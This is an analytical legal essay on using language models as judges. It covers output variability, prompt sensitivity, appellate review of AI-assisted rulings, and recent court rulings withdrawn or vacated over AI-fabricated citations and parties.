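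Exact ties are rare, but the argument also covers judges who rule against the more likely view to avoid a worse mistake, as in the earlier example of the deposit statute. Suppose a judge is 90% sure that the defendant should win, but wrongly ruling for the defendant would be 20 times as bad as wrongly ruling for the plaintiff. The expected harm is 0.1 × 20 = 2 if she rules for the defendant and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if she rules for the plaintiff, so she rules for the plaintiff.

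Cox doesn't treat this as a reason to stop asking for explanations that match decisions, and it would be a weak one. Judges can be more open than Mann. They often write that a question is close, and they can cite some legal tiebreakers, such as the rule of lenity, which resolves doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. Cox accepts that judges sometimes admit to uncertainty, though she thinks doing so has drawbacks. She believes such mismatches are common, but her evidence is thought experiments and her own reconstructions of a few real cases, including *Brown v. Board of Education*.

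Mann's omission also does less harm than the one in Reyes's case. Mann's coin favored nobody, and if the intersection had been empty, he would have ruled for Primo without tossing it. The point for age counts against every young defendant, and a court that knew about it could remove it.

Cox also objects that if designers build one legal theory into an AI judge, it will follow that theory even when the result would be disastrous under another plausible theory. In the example with the 90% judge, it would rule for the defendant every time. For simplicity, she assumes a machine that follows fixed rules. A language model has no single theory built in, so it might avoid this mistake. But neither the court nor the supplier could tell whether or how it had weighed the theories.

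## Why the same model can decide the same case differently

A language model may weigh the same theories differently from one run to the next. In the close version of the deposit case, where the walls are both faded and scuffed, it might rule for the tenant, then for the landlord when the clerk submits the same file again. Suppose it favors the tenant in 70% of runs. Two runs will then disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time.

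### Random draws and rounding

The obvious source of this variability is sampling, the random draw behind each token. Lowering the temperature makes the output less variable. In the earlier "Judgment for the" example, halving the temperature would cut the chance that two runs disagree from 39% to 21%. At temperature zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same text.

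In practice, the same model often gives different results for the same input because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bfloat16, a compact number format that many models use. Just above 1, this format can store only numbers about 0.0078 apart. If a chip adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds down to 1 again.

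A model does an enormous number of these sums for each token. Their order depends on things the user never sees, such as the type and number of chips and how many requests the server processes together (the batch size). The rounding matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of two runs that Yuan and colleagues compared, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. If an opinion reaches a near-tie between "ordinary" and "excessive" wear, that word and everything after it may depend on the rounding.

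Yuan and colleagues tested four small models on math and coding problems at temperature zero, using twelve combinations of chips and batch sizes. One reasoning model's score on a 30-question math competition varied across these combinations with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, or nearly three questions. When the model ran in a more precise 32-bit format, its score was the same in every combination.

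Engineers have since worked on removing this variation. In a September 2025 post in *Connectionism* (2025), the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He attributed it mainly to the changing load on servers, which changes the batch size (quoted in Willison, 2025). A litigant's result could therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Thinking Machines released code that gives the same results whatever the batch size, and demonstrated it on a small model.

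These remedies have drawbacks. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against making models deterministic, points out that deterministic methods run slower and that updated drivers or software libraries can also change the numbers. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) tested a fix that takes little extra computing, but it only reduced the differences between number formats and did not remove them. A court can probably make a ruling exactly repeatable if it runs its own model on its own machines and changes nothing, but it has much less control if it rents a model over the internet.

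The supplier may also replace the model. Suttle and Lillis had to use a newer version of Gemini for their follow-up tests because Google had withdrawn the one they started with. A replacement can be harder to notice if the software requests the latest version. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) did this in its main experiment without recording which version it used, although a check on the same day did record it. A court that didn't record the version might be unable to say later which model had proposed a ruling.

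### Five hundred cases, twenty times each

The main study of this problem in law is *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025). They took 500 decisions of the US federal appeal courts in which one judge had dissented. They had OpenAI's o1 model summarize each case in three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side, and instructed it to present both sides with equal strength. The model also changed the names, because the original decisions were probably in the training data of the models being tested.

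Blair-Stanek and Van Durme then gave every summary to three models 20 times at temperature zero and asked which party should win. They called a model unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers differed from the rest.

| Model | Questions with unstable answers | Answers that agreed with the real court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

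They also tested o1, whose temperature users cannot lower, on 50 of the questions, and it was unstable on 14 (28%).

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme deliberately chose hard cases, so these rates would greatly overstate the problem for a court that mostly hears easy ones. The measure also treats a model whose answers split 19 to 1 the same as one whose answers split 10 to 10, although two runs would disagree about 10% of the time in the first case and half the time in the second. It can also miss instability, because a model that gives the minority answer in 5% of runs will still give 20 identical answers 36% of the time.

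All these models are now old, but the newer ones that Suttle and Lillis tested were not fully consistent either. Given only the facts and the legal question in 15 split cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its more common answer 95% to 97% of the time, depending on how much reasoning it did. The figure was 89% to 93% for GPT-5.1 and just over 70% for the two least consistent small models. These figures are averages over runs, so they are not directly comparable with the percentages in the table.

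Models are often more consistent on other tasks. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), 12 models judged the same material five times at temperature zero, and agreement between runs never fell below 95%.

### Judge Newsom's thirty queries

Federal judge Kevin Newsom encountered this variability in a real case. Joseph Deleon had robbed a store by pointing a gun at the cashier, whom he apparently never touched. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. Rosenbaum wrote in *United States v. Deleon* (2024) that precedent required the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, to uphold the increase. Newsom agreed but thought the precedent was wrong, and he asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained".

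Newsom asked Claude the question twice and was unsettled to get two slightly different answers. He then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each, opening a new chat every time. ChatGPT's answers varied by a sentence or two, and Claude gave more examples in some answers than in others. But all 30 answers centered on bodily force or on objects such as handcuffs, and Newsom called this shared content a "common core". One of his clerks also asked an OpenAI model at temperature zero and got much the same answer.

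In his concurrence, Newsom gives two reasons for tolerating the variation. Companies set chatbots to vary their wording because most users want some variety. And if a judge could ask every speaker of American English what the phrase means, no two would answer in identical words, so a tool that reflects ordinary speech should vary a little too.

That is reasonable for a definition, because its wording can vary without changing who wins the case. But Newsom did not ask the models whether Deleon had physically restrained the cashier, and he points out that other researchers do ask models to decide such questions. If some runs answer yes and others no, their verdicts have no common core.

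One post on The Volokh Conspiracy replies that answers that change when someone repeats the question must be opinions, because empirical facts do not change. That inference is too strong, because two honest surveys of the public will also give slightly different results. A better objection is that 30 answers from three chatbots are not equivalent to a survey of 30 people.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested whether models reflect how people divide over a case. They used 138 invented insurance disputes that about 1,300 Americans had already judged, and compared each model's leaning with the share of people who thought the policy covered the loss. GPT-4 did best, but it predicted the majority view only 83% of the time, even with the cutoff between yes and no chosen to fit the human answers. In one dispute, a bathtub full of paint leaked through a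 floor. GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17% of people thought the policy covered the loss.

### Different words and a different order

Strictly speaking, changing the wording or order of a prompt creates a new question, so a different answer is not run-to-run variability, but a litigant who loses because of such a change is unlikely to care about the distinction. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that using a model to interpret legal texts is unreliable if small changes to the prompt reverse its answer.

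Purushothama and colleagues asked 15 models about 138 insurance disputes, wording each question in nine ways. One version asked whether the loss was covered, "yes or no", another reversed the order to "no or yes", and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. The researchers read the models' probabilities directly, so random sampling did not affect the answers. The answer was the same for all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

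That figure makes the models look worse than they would be in a courtroom. Most of the models were small or had little training beyond predicting text, and some of the questions would confuse people too, such as whether they disagree that John is not covered. GPT-4 gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 disputes. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the answers were unanimous only a third of the time.

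The practical danger is that someone will reword the question until the model gives the answer they want, which Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping". They report that Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, showed how easily subtle edits to a prompt can produce the desired answer. A court could prevent this by choosing its wording before it sees the case and not changing it afterwards, although any bias in that wording would then affect every case.

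The order of the arguments affects the results of at least some models, separately from the quality of the advocates. Suttle and Lillis conclude that for almost all their models, reversing the two sides changed more results than ordinary variability would. However, they measured ordinary variability by how often a model gave its less common answer, which understates it, because two runs can disagree nearly twice as often as that. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 at its higher reasoning setting, two runs would disagree at most 6% of the time, while reversing the order changed 18% of results, so the effect is clear. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, two runs could disagree up to 15% of the time and reversing the order changed only 11% of results, so order may have had no effect. These comparisons are rough, because the repeated runs contained no arguments.

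### What voting can and cannot fix

A court could run the case several times and take a majority vote. If the model favors the tenant in 70% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that at least three of five go her way is

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

With 21 runs it is about 97%. Closer cases need far more runs. If the model leans toward the tenant by only 55% to 45%, a majority of five runs favors her 59% of the time, and it takes about 100 runs to raise that to 84%.

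Taking more votes makes the result more likely to match the model's leaning, which may be wrong. If the landlord should have won, a single run gets the case right 30% of the time, a majority vote of five runs does so 16% of the time, and a vote of 21 runs about 3%. Hasday's majority of predicted judges has the same weakness.

In the 500 split cases, the models' leanings matched the court's decision only slightly more often than chance, and Gemini's did worse. Adding different models to the vote might not help much, because any two of the three agreed on 70% to 79% of answers, far more often than any of them agreed with the court. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the models may agree because they were trained similarly or because the summaries favored one side.

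A vote also leaves the court with several opinions. If the tenant wins three to two, the court might publish one of the three opinions in her favor, and the landlord would never learn that two opinions had favored him.

### Why a fixed seed is not a reason

The software's random draws come from a program that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Suppose the tenant wins with seed 41 and the landlord with seed 42. If the court always uses 41, the tenant wins every time anyone reruns the case, as long as nothing else changes. But GPT-4o was still unstable on 43% of questions when Blair-Stanek and Van Durme fixed the seed.

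Repeatability is useful because an investigator can replay the ruling. If the court chooses the seed before anyone sees the case, a clerk also cannot keep trying seeds until she likes the result. But the landlord learns nothing about the paint from being told that the seed was 41. Judge Baker could make her coin tosses repeatable by reading them from a printed list, and her rulings would be no better justified. Similarly, setting the temperature to zero can turn a 51% leaning into the same answer every time without making that answer any better supported.

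Reading the opinions may not reveal the inconsistency. In the 500-case study, a legal expert read pairs of opposite answers that the same model had given to the same question, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. In a dispute over limits on commercial speech, the test was whether the restriction went further than necessary, and the models' finding on that point changed with the side they ruled for.

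Under the text view, both opinions might count as justified. The causal view is harder to satisfy, because the evidence about the walls cannot explain why the tenant won this time. It may have influenced the model in every run, but in another run it led to the opposite result. The court could at least disclose that the runs disagreed, and put the opinion it adopts into the prompt for later cases so that the next tenant has a better chance of the same treatment.

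One reply is that human judgment varies too. *Caveat Lector* (2024) observes that identical questions should get identical answers, but also that different lawyers may answer the same question differently. All 500 cases had divided the judges who heard them, so a litigant's result already depends partly on which judges he gets. Courts accept this kind of luck, but not every kind. For example, Judge Shull lost his job for tossing a coin.

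### Variation as a warning

Variation can also be useful if it shows which cases are hard, because a court could send those to a human judge. There is some evidence from outside law that it does. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* ran a model five times over the same material, and the model gave a probability with each verdict. The verdict changed only when the average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) repeatedly asked GPT-5 the same 16 questions about two cancer research papers, and the answers varied on only five questions. On several of those, GPT-5 alternated between the experts' consensus and the view of the one expert who disagreed.

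But this warning often fails to appear. If a model gives one answer 70% of the time and the other 30%, five runs will all agree about 17% of the time. More seriously, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 20 identical answers on 447 of the 500 questions that had split a panel of judges. The three models also tended to be unstable on different questions, with all three unstable on only 24. A judge therefore has good reason to look more closely at a case when runs disagree, but little reason to skip a case just because they agree.

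## How an appeal court can review machine reasoning

If the judge misses a mistake, the losing side can appeal, but an appeal court doesn't simply decide the case again. A rule called the standard of review sets how much the court defers to the original decision, and so how closely it looks. American courts developed their standards for reviewing decisions made by people.

### Three standards

Suppose the deposit dispute is large enough for a full trial and an ordinary appeal. If the landlord argues that the trial judge misread the deposit statute, the appeal judges interpret it for themselves and give the trial judge's reading no special weight. Lawyers call this de novo, or fresh, review.

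If the tenant argues that a neighbor's dog broke the door, she is challenging a finding of fact. Federal appeal judges can set aside a trial judge's finding only if it is "clearly erroneous". Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), they need a "definite and firm conviction" that the trial judge made a mistake. They can't reverse the finding merely because they would have weighed the evidence differently.

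Other rulings are choices, such as whether to accept photographs that arrive a day late. For these, appeal judges ask whether the trial judge abused her discretion, which usually means she made a legal error or chose something no reasonable judge would have chosen.

A machine's errors of law therefore get no protection on appeal, but its findings of fact could get a great deal. Under *Anderson*, appeal judges must accept any account of the evidence that is plausible in light of the whole record, and language models are very good at writing plausible accounts. Suppose a model classifies the scuffed walls as ordinary wear in 70% of runs and as damage in the other 30%. If the evidence permits both views, an appeal court applying *Anderson* would have to uphold whichever one the model happened to produce.

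### Whether the reasons for deference survive

In *Anderson*, a city had rejected a 39-year-old schoolteacher for the job of recreation director and hired a 24-year-old man. The trial judge found that she was better qualified and that the city had turned her down because of her sex. An appeal court read the same record, decided the job was mainly about athletics, and preferred the man. The U.S. Supreme Court thought both readings were plausible, so the trial judge's finding had to stand.

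The justices gave several reasons for deferring to trial judges. A trial judge sees the witnesses, and she becomes skilled at finding facts because she does it all the time. A second full examination would take a lot of judges' time and probably add little accuracy. The parties have also put their effort into persuading one judge, and making them persuade three more is too much to ask.

If a model found the facts from a transcript, it had no better view of the witnesses than the appeal judges have. That alone would not end deference, because *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* also protects findings based entirely on documents. Justice Blackmun declined to join that part of the opinion. The opposing theory, that appeal judges may reconsider findings that don't depend on credibility, came from an opinion by Jerome Frank, the legal realist.

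A court could measure the model's skill by testing it on, say, a thousand old disputes about wear. The error rate would give an appeal court better evidence of skill than a judge's years of experience do. Without a test on similar cases, the appeal court has no evidence of skill to justify deferring to the model.

Appeal judges' time is still scarce, but their review may be more valuable when a machine made the first decision. A person might immediately notice that the model had confused the date of a photograph with the date of the damage. A landlord who has argued his case only to software is also making a modest request when he asks for one person to consider it.

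### The proposal for fresh review

*Rethinking Appellate Review in the Age of AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions*, by the Louisiana appeals judge Scott Schlegel, suggests ending deference to AI-assisted rulings. Fresh review would extend to findings of fact, rulings on evidence and awards of damages whenever AI helped to produce them. Schlegel argues that a human judge can explain how she weighed the evidence, while a model's workings are opaque and its training data may contain biases that an appeal court cannot examine.

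Schlegel concedes that his proposal would give appeal courts more work and could slow them down, and he would let the standard change as AI becomes easier to explain. A bigger problem is deciding which rulings the proposal covers. An "AI-assisted" ruling could include one where the judge heard every witness, decided the case herself and asked a model to shorten her draft. Three appeal judges reading a transcript would probably be less able than she was to tell which witnesses were lying.

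The rule would also penalize honesty, because only judges who disclosed their use of AI would lose deference. A narrower rule would avoid the first problem by applying fresh review only when the model found the facts or proposed the result. Courts already make some exceptions to deference. In a law review note, Zobrosky describes a line of Supreme Court cases suggesting that appeal courts can independently review facts on which constitutional rights depend.

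### Findings copied from a party

Judges have long signed findings that someone else wrote. The trial judge in *Anderson* announced in a short memorandum that a schoolteacher had won, then asked her lawyer to write detailed findings. The appeal court thought this justified closer scrutiny of the findings. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and held that findings are the court's own even if the judge copies them word for word from the winning side.

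A judge who chose the result and had a model write it up could rely on that rule. But the justices noted that the judge in *Anderson* had supplied the framework, that the city had objected at length to the lawyer's draft, and that the final findings differed considerably from it. Parties rarely see a model's draft, so they usually cannot object to it. The judge in *Anderson* also knew which side the lawyer represented and could allow for that when reading her draft, whereas a model's biases may be unknown.

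*Anderson* is less helpful to a judge who asked the model who should win. The Supreme Court saw no reason to doubt that the findings in that case were the trial judge's own "considered conclusions", whereas in an AI-rendered ruling the dispute is about whether the conclusions are the judge's own.

### The model as a magistrate

Federal law already has a procedure in which one judge proposes a decision and another makes it. On certain motions, a magistrate judge hears the evidence and recommends a result. The parties can object to particular findings, and a district judge then decides those points anew.

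In *United States v. Raddatz* (1980), a man facing a gun charge said federal agents had obtained his statements by promising to drop the case. The magistrate believed the agents. The district judge read the transcript, heard the lawyers' arguments and agreed with the magistrate without hearing the witnesses. By five votes to four, the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was enough, because the law required the judge to decide the matter afresh but not to hold a new hearing. The judge kept full control and could have recalled the witnesses.

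But the Court warned that a judge could raise "serious questions" by rejecting a magistrate's view of a witness without hearing that witness. In a later appeal, Bea, a federal judge, wrote that most circuits require a new hearing before a judge departs from credibility findings that favored a criminal defendant.

A court could treat a model's proposed ruling as a magistrate's report. Both sides would receive it, and if the landlord objected to the finding about the paint, the judge would decide that point herself. This would provide much of what Schlegel wants, but sooner, and from a judge who can still call witnesses. This procedure would work best for disputes that depend on documents. If credibility matters and the model has only read a transcript, no neutral person has watched the witnesses testify, so the judge should hear them.

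Magistrates are also subject to safeguards that a court would have to recreate for AI. District judges appoint them and can remove them, and the law requires them to be competent and impartial.

### Whether the judge considered the record

A judge's signature on a machine's proposal does not show that the judge read the file. The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in a long dispute over what agents could charge for selling livestock in Kansas City. The agents claimed that the Secretary of Agriculture had cut their rates without reading or hearing any of the evidence, relying only on private talks with his staff.

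In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court held that market agents were entitled to try to prove that the Secretary of Agriculture had set their rates without considering the evidence himself. The Secretary had stated in his order that he had carefully considered the whole record, but the Court refused to treat that as conclusive, since officials could then satisfy the law "by mere assertion". The case is famous for the rule that the one who decides must hear. In a second *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Court struck down the rates because the agents had not received a full and fair hearing.

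The Secretary then set rates again, and the agents' lawyers questioned him at trial about how much of the record he had studied. The U.S. Supreme Court disapproved of this questioning in *United States v. Morgan* in 1941. So a decision-maker must consider the evidence, but the losing side usually can't question him about whether he did.

Software records could make the duty easier to enforce. If a log shows that a judge opened a 40-page proposed award and signed it two minutes later, nobody needs to question her about her thoughts. Asking to see the model's proposal doesn't probe her thoughts either. Her own prompts are a harder case, because a prompt like "I don't believe the landlord, write it up" is close to a private note to a clerk. A reasonable compromise would disclose prompts in which she asked for findings or a result and protect those in which she asked only for better prose. Someone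 other than the judge might have to sort them.

### Reasons supplied later

In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to uphold an agency's order on grounds the agency had not given. The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped managers from benefiting from shares they bought during their company's reorganization, relying on what it took to be established rules about trustees. The justices found that those rules didn't support the order.

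If courts applied this rule to AI-rendered rulings, a supplier could not save a badly reasoned opinion by having an expert testify that the model is usually right. In an ordinary appeal, by contrast, the court can generally uphold a correct judgment even if the judge gave the wrong legal reason. That makes sense when the law allows only one result. But when the result depends on a choice between reasonable alternatives, an appeal court that upheld the judgment would be making a choice that nobody below had properly made.

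However, *Chenery* does little to stop rationalization. The Commission took years to issue the same order again with new reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947. A language model could produce new reasons in seconds.

In *Judicial Review of Commissioner HAL 9000*, Leis (2023) argues that courts cannot evaluate an AI adjudicator's reasoning the way they evaluate a human official's, and sets out to develop a new standard for reviewing its findings of fact. Courts could instead examine how the agency designed and tested the model. *Machine Rulemaking*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that this evidence would often satisfy existing law, but that a carefully designed model can still produce arbitrary results. Amazon, for example, spent years on a program to rank job applicants and abandoned it after it marked down résumés containing the word "women's".

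The note also gives the example of a statute requiring an agency to weigh three factors. The agency can show that it gave the model data on all three, but the model might put 99.99% of its weight on two of them. The note therefore favors more emphasis on checking models once they are in use. A court that relied on a model could do the same by auditing a sample of its rulings every few months.

### What the record would have to contain

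Appeal judges work from the record, so someone has to save the relevant material before any appeal. That includes the model version and its settings. The court would also need a right to use that version later, since suppliers withdraw old models.

The court also has to save the prompts and sources so that an appeal court can detect leading instructions and wrong files. These should include any standing instructions the supplier added, which the clerk may never have seen, and any statutes or cases the software retrieved. The appeal court can compare the original output with the signed opinion to see what the judge changed.

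Discarded drafts are easy to overlook. If the model favors the tenant in 70% of runs, a clerk who prefers the landlord can keep asking, and the chance that at least one of five independent drafts favors him is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

The draft she keeps may look perfectly sound. Only the other drafts would show that she had gone looking for it.

In the First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), a judge volunteered some of this information. Eleven taxpayers with appeals worth about £15 million wanted documents from HMRC, the UK tax authority. Judge Christopher McNall ordered HMRC to hand over some of them and explained that he had used Microsoft's Copilot Chat to summarize the papers. He said he had checked the summaries, treated them only as a first draft, and done no legal research with AI. According to Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling*,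 this appears to be the first published UK decision of its kind.

McNall chose a suitable case. He decided it on written submissions, heard no witnesses and did not have to judge anyone's honesty. The parties had written the submissions, so they could see whether he had missed an argument. He also adopted a middle course that neither side had proposed, which is some evidence that he did his own thinking.

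But the decision doesn't include the prompts, the summaries or the version of Copilot. If a summary had made one of HMRC's arguments sound weaker than it was, HMRC would have had no way to find out. An appeal might not have helped, because appeal judges give lower tribunals a good deal of latitude on orders like this. In *His Majesty's Revenue and Customs v Ducas Ltd* (2025), a later case about a disclosure order, the Upper Tribunal considered whether the order fell within the lower tribunal's discretion.

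People who aren't told whether AI was used in a decision have to guess. Thomas Elsbury, a specialist in tax relief for research, noticed that HMRC's letters rejecting claims were oddly uniform, and asked in 2023 whether it was using AI. HMRC refused to say, arguing that an answer could help fraudsters. Tax Journal's *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims* reports that a tribunal ordered it to answer. The legal publisher SCL covered the ruling in September 2025. Elsbury had to litigate just to learn whether there was any use of AI to challenge. A court could spare parties this step by stating in each ruling what AI did.

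### Running the case again

If the landlord loses, then gives the same file to the same model again and wins, he has shown that the file did not fully determine the model's answer, but not that the first answer was wrong. A second loss would not have shown that the first answer was right.

One favorable run may not show that the case was close. If the model favors the tenant 95% of the time, a landlord who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer in his favor. He should have to report every run, and preferably agree on the number beforehand. Even 20 runs give only a rough estimate. If 14 favor the tenant, the true rate at which the model favors the tenant could easily be from about 50% to 90%.

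American appeal courts would probably not accept this as a ground of appeal by itself. They normally consider only the record from the court below, so the landlord would have to present his runs there first, perhaps in a motion for a new trial. *Anderson* would also count against him, because a finding can stand even if other judges would have decided the other way. His best reply is that here the same decider, not a second judge, reached the opposite result on the same evidence. If the trial judge simply adopted the model's answer, that is a good reason to have a human judge decide the case afresh.

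Reruns are more useful when the landlord can point to a specific mistake. Appeal courts generally ignore errors that made no difference to the outcome, and with a human judge they have to estimate whether an error mattered. Suppose the tenant's photographs came from a different apartment. If the tenant wins 90 runs in 100 with those photographs and 20 in 100 with the right ones, the mistake probably decided the case, provided the judge followed the model. If she wins 90 times with either set, the mistake probably didn't affect the model's answer, although the appeal court would still have to check whether the correct evidence supports the ruling.

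### Having one model review another

Courts with too many rulings to check might ask a second model to review them. Suppose the first model decides 1,000 cases and gets 10% wrong, which is 100 rulings. If the reviewer misses 20% of the errors and people correct the rest, 20 wrong rulings remain, or 2% of the total. But if the reviewer shares the first model's blind spots and misses 70% of the errors, 70 wrong rulings remain, or 7%. (These rates are invented.)

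Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different errors. Three independent reviewers who each miss 20% of errors would, on average, all miss fewer than one of the 100. Three copies of the same model could all miss the same 70, for example by misreading one section of the deposit statute.

A reviewer can also object to rulings that were right. If e is the first model's error rate, m the share of errors the reviewer misses, and f the share of correct rulings it wrongly reverses, the final error rate is

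e × m + (1 − e) × f

If f is 5%, meaning the reviewer reverses 5% of correct rulings, the independent reviewer leaves 6.5% of all rulings wrong. The reviewer with shared blind spots leaves 11.5% wrong, which is worse than having no review. The reviewer with shared blind spots would reduce errors only if it reversed fewer than about 3.3% of correct rulings.

The reviewer should therefore flag rulings for a person to examine, not reverse them itself. Even the poor reviewer could then be useful, because it can read every case. If losing parties appeal only one wrong ruling in five, a flawless appeal court corrects 20 of the 100 errors and leaves 80. The poor reviewer would flag 30 of the 100 errors, along with 45 correct rulings. If people judged all 75 flagged cases correctly, 70 errors would remain.

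A court can estimate how many errors two models share by giving both a set of cases with known answers and counting the ones they both get wrong. It should use models from different developers and give the reviewing model the file before the first model's opinion, so that a persuasive opinion doesn't influence it. Models from different developers may still share errors, since the models that decided the 500 split appeals agreed with one another far more often than with the real courts. The court can catch some errors, such as invented citations, without a second model. Ordinary software can look up every citation in a database of real cases, and it doesn't share a language model's tendency to invent them.

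## What courts have done with rulings that contained AI errors

Since 2025, several American judges have issued rulings that contained cases, quotations or people that an AI system had made up. Opposing lawyers, reporters and appeal judges found the errors only after the rulings were public.

### The withdrawn CorMedix opinion

On June 30, 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. In a later letter to the office that administers the federal courts, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, breaking both the judge's rules and the school's. An early draft of the ruling then went onto the court's public docket without the usual checks.

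The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion* (2025) reprints part of a letter in which CorMedix's lawyers pointed out that the opinion misstated the outcomes of three earlier cases and attributed quotations to decisions that don't contain them. In all three cases the court had granted a motion to dismiss, but the opinion treated it as denied, so precedents that might have helped CorMedix seemed to help the shareholders. Software that only checks whether a cited case exists would not have caught this kind of mistake.

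Neals withdrew the opinion the next day and filed a corrected one in August, according to Law360's *In re CorMedix Inc. Securities Litigation*. In a footnote to the new opinion, he acknowledged that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", without mentioning ChatGPT. In October, Neals described the intern's role after Charles Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask about it.

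Neals wrote that the quick withdrawal had avoided irreparable harm. But Above the Law's *Federal Judge Pulls Opinion With Fake Quotes* (2025) reported that shareholders suing another company, Outlook Therapeutics, had already cited the opinion as persuasive precedent. The defendants had to use part of their briefs to address the opinion's errors.

### Invented parties in Mississippi

In *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the judge replaced the faulty text of his ruling but kept the result. A 2025 Mississippi law restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs in public schools and colleges. Teachers, students and parents sued, and on July 20, 2025, federal judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, a short emergency ban on enforcing parts of the law.

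Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, lists the errors in the judge's order. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, including the Mississippi Library Association. It also named two officials whom nobody had sued. It quoted four phrases, including "critical race theory", that do not appear in the law. It stated without evidence that three universities had already canceled programs, and it cited declarations from four people who appear nowhere in the record.

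Wingate (2025) blamed a law clerk's use of Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to summarize the docket. He wrote that an early draft was docketed by mistake without being reviewed. Several sentences in his letter are nearly identical to sentences in Neals's, which is dated a day earlier. In both cases the public has little more than the judge's word for what happened, though the similar wording doesn't make either account false.

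The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days after the order. On July 23 the court replaced the order on the docket with a corrected version still dated July 20. Within a week the news site Mississippi Today had found that the corrected version cited a 1974 appeal decision, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, that does not seem to exist. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge's Order* (2025) repeated the finding. Wingate's explanation does not cover this mistake. Either his normal review failed to catch it, or his chambers skipped that review for the corrected version as well as the original.

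The state also asked the court to put the original order back in the public file. Wingate refused and called the errors "clerical". In his letter, he explained that he meant a failure to confirm information, not a mistake in "core legal reasoning", and that he had removed the original so that nobody would cite it. The risk of citation was real, as CorMedix shows, but the word "clerical" is hard to defend. To get a restraining order, plaintiffs must show that they would suffer irreparable harm without it, and three universities canceling programs would have been evidence of that harm.

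In August 2025 Wingate replaced the temporary restraining order with a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the case ends. He had better evidence this time. Three witnesses testified under oath and the state called none, according to the injunction order, *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi. But Wingate referred back to the corrected restraining order for part of his reasoning, including whether the plaintiffs were entitled to sue.

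### Why the Fifth Circuit chose a new judge

The state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas. At oral argument, one judge asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision (Brewer, 2026, *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*). On October 22, 2026, the panel vacated (canceled) the injunction and sent the case back for a different judge to hear.

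The fabrications were only part of the reason. Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026) reprints passages in which Judge Jerry Smith wrote that Wingate had also misread the law, apparently "to satisfy a policy agenda". The panel faulted him for accepting the plaintiffs' claims while barely considering the state's arguments. An appeal court can vacate an injunction for such legal mistakes whether or not AI was involved, so the case doesn't show what would happen to a ruling that was legally sound apart from a few invented citations.

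AI mattered more to the decision to assign a new judge. Appeal courts rarely take a case away from a judge, and the Fifth Circuit has two tests for when to do it. The Legal 500's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) reproduces the panel's discussion of the three factors in the first test. The panel asked whether Wingate would struggle to give up views based on findings that proved wrong, whether returning the case to him would make the public think less of the courts, and whether assigning a new judge would waste too much work.

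On the first factor, the panel noted that Wingate had cut the invented facts from his order but never explained why the order should stand without them. The panel thought this might show that he would struggle to set his earlier view aside, and that embarrassment could tempt him to prove he had been right.

Catharina Haynes, the third judge on the panel, joined only the final paragraph, which vacates the injunction and orders the reassignment. The panel did not decide whether the law is constitutional. It also did not sanction Wingate (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*).

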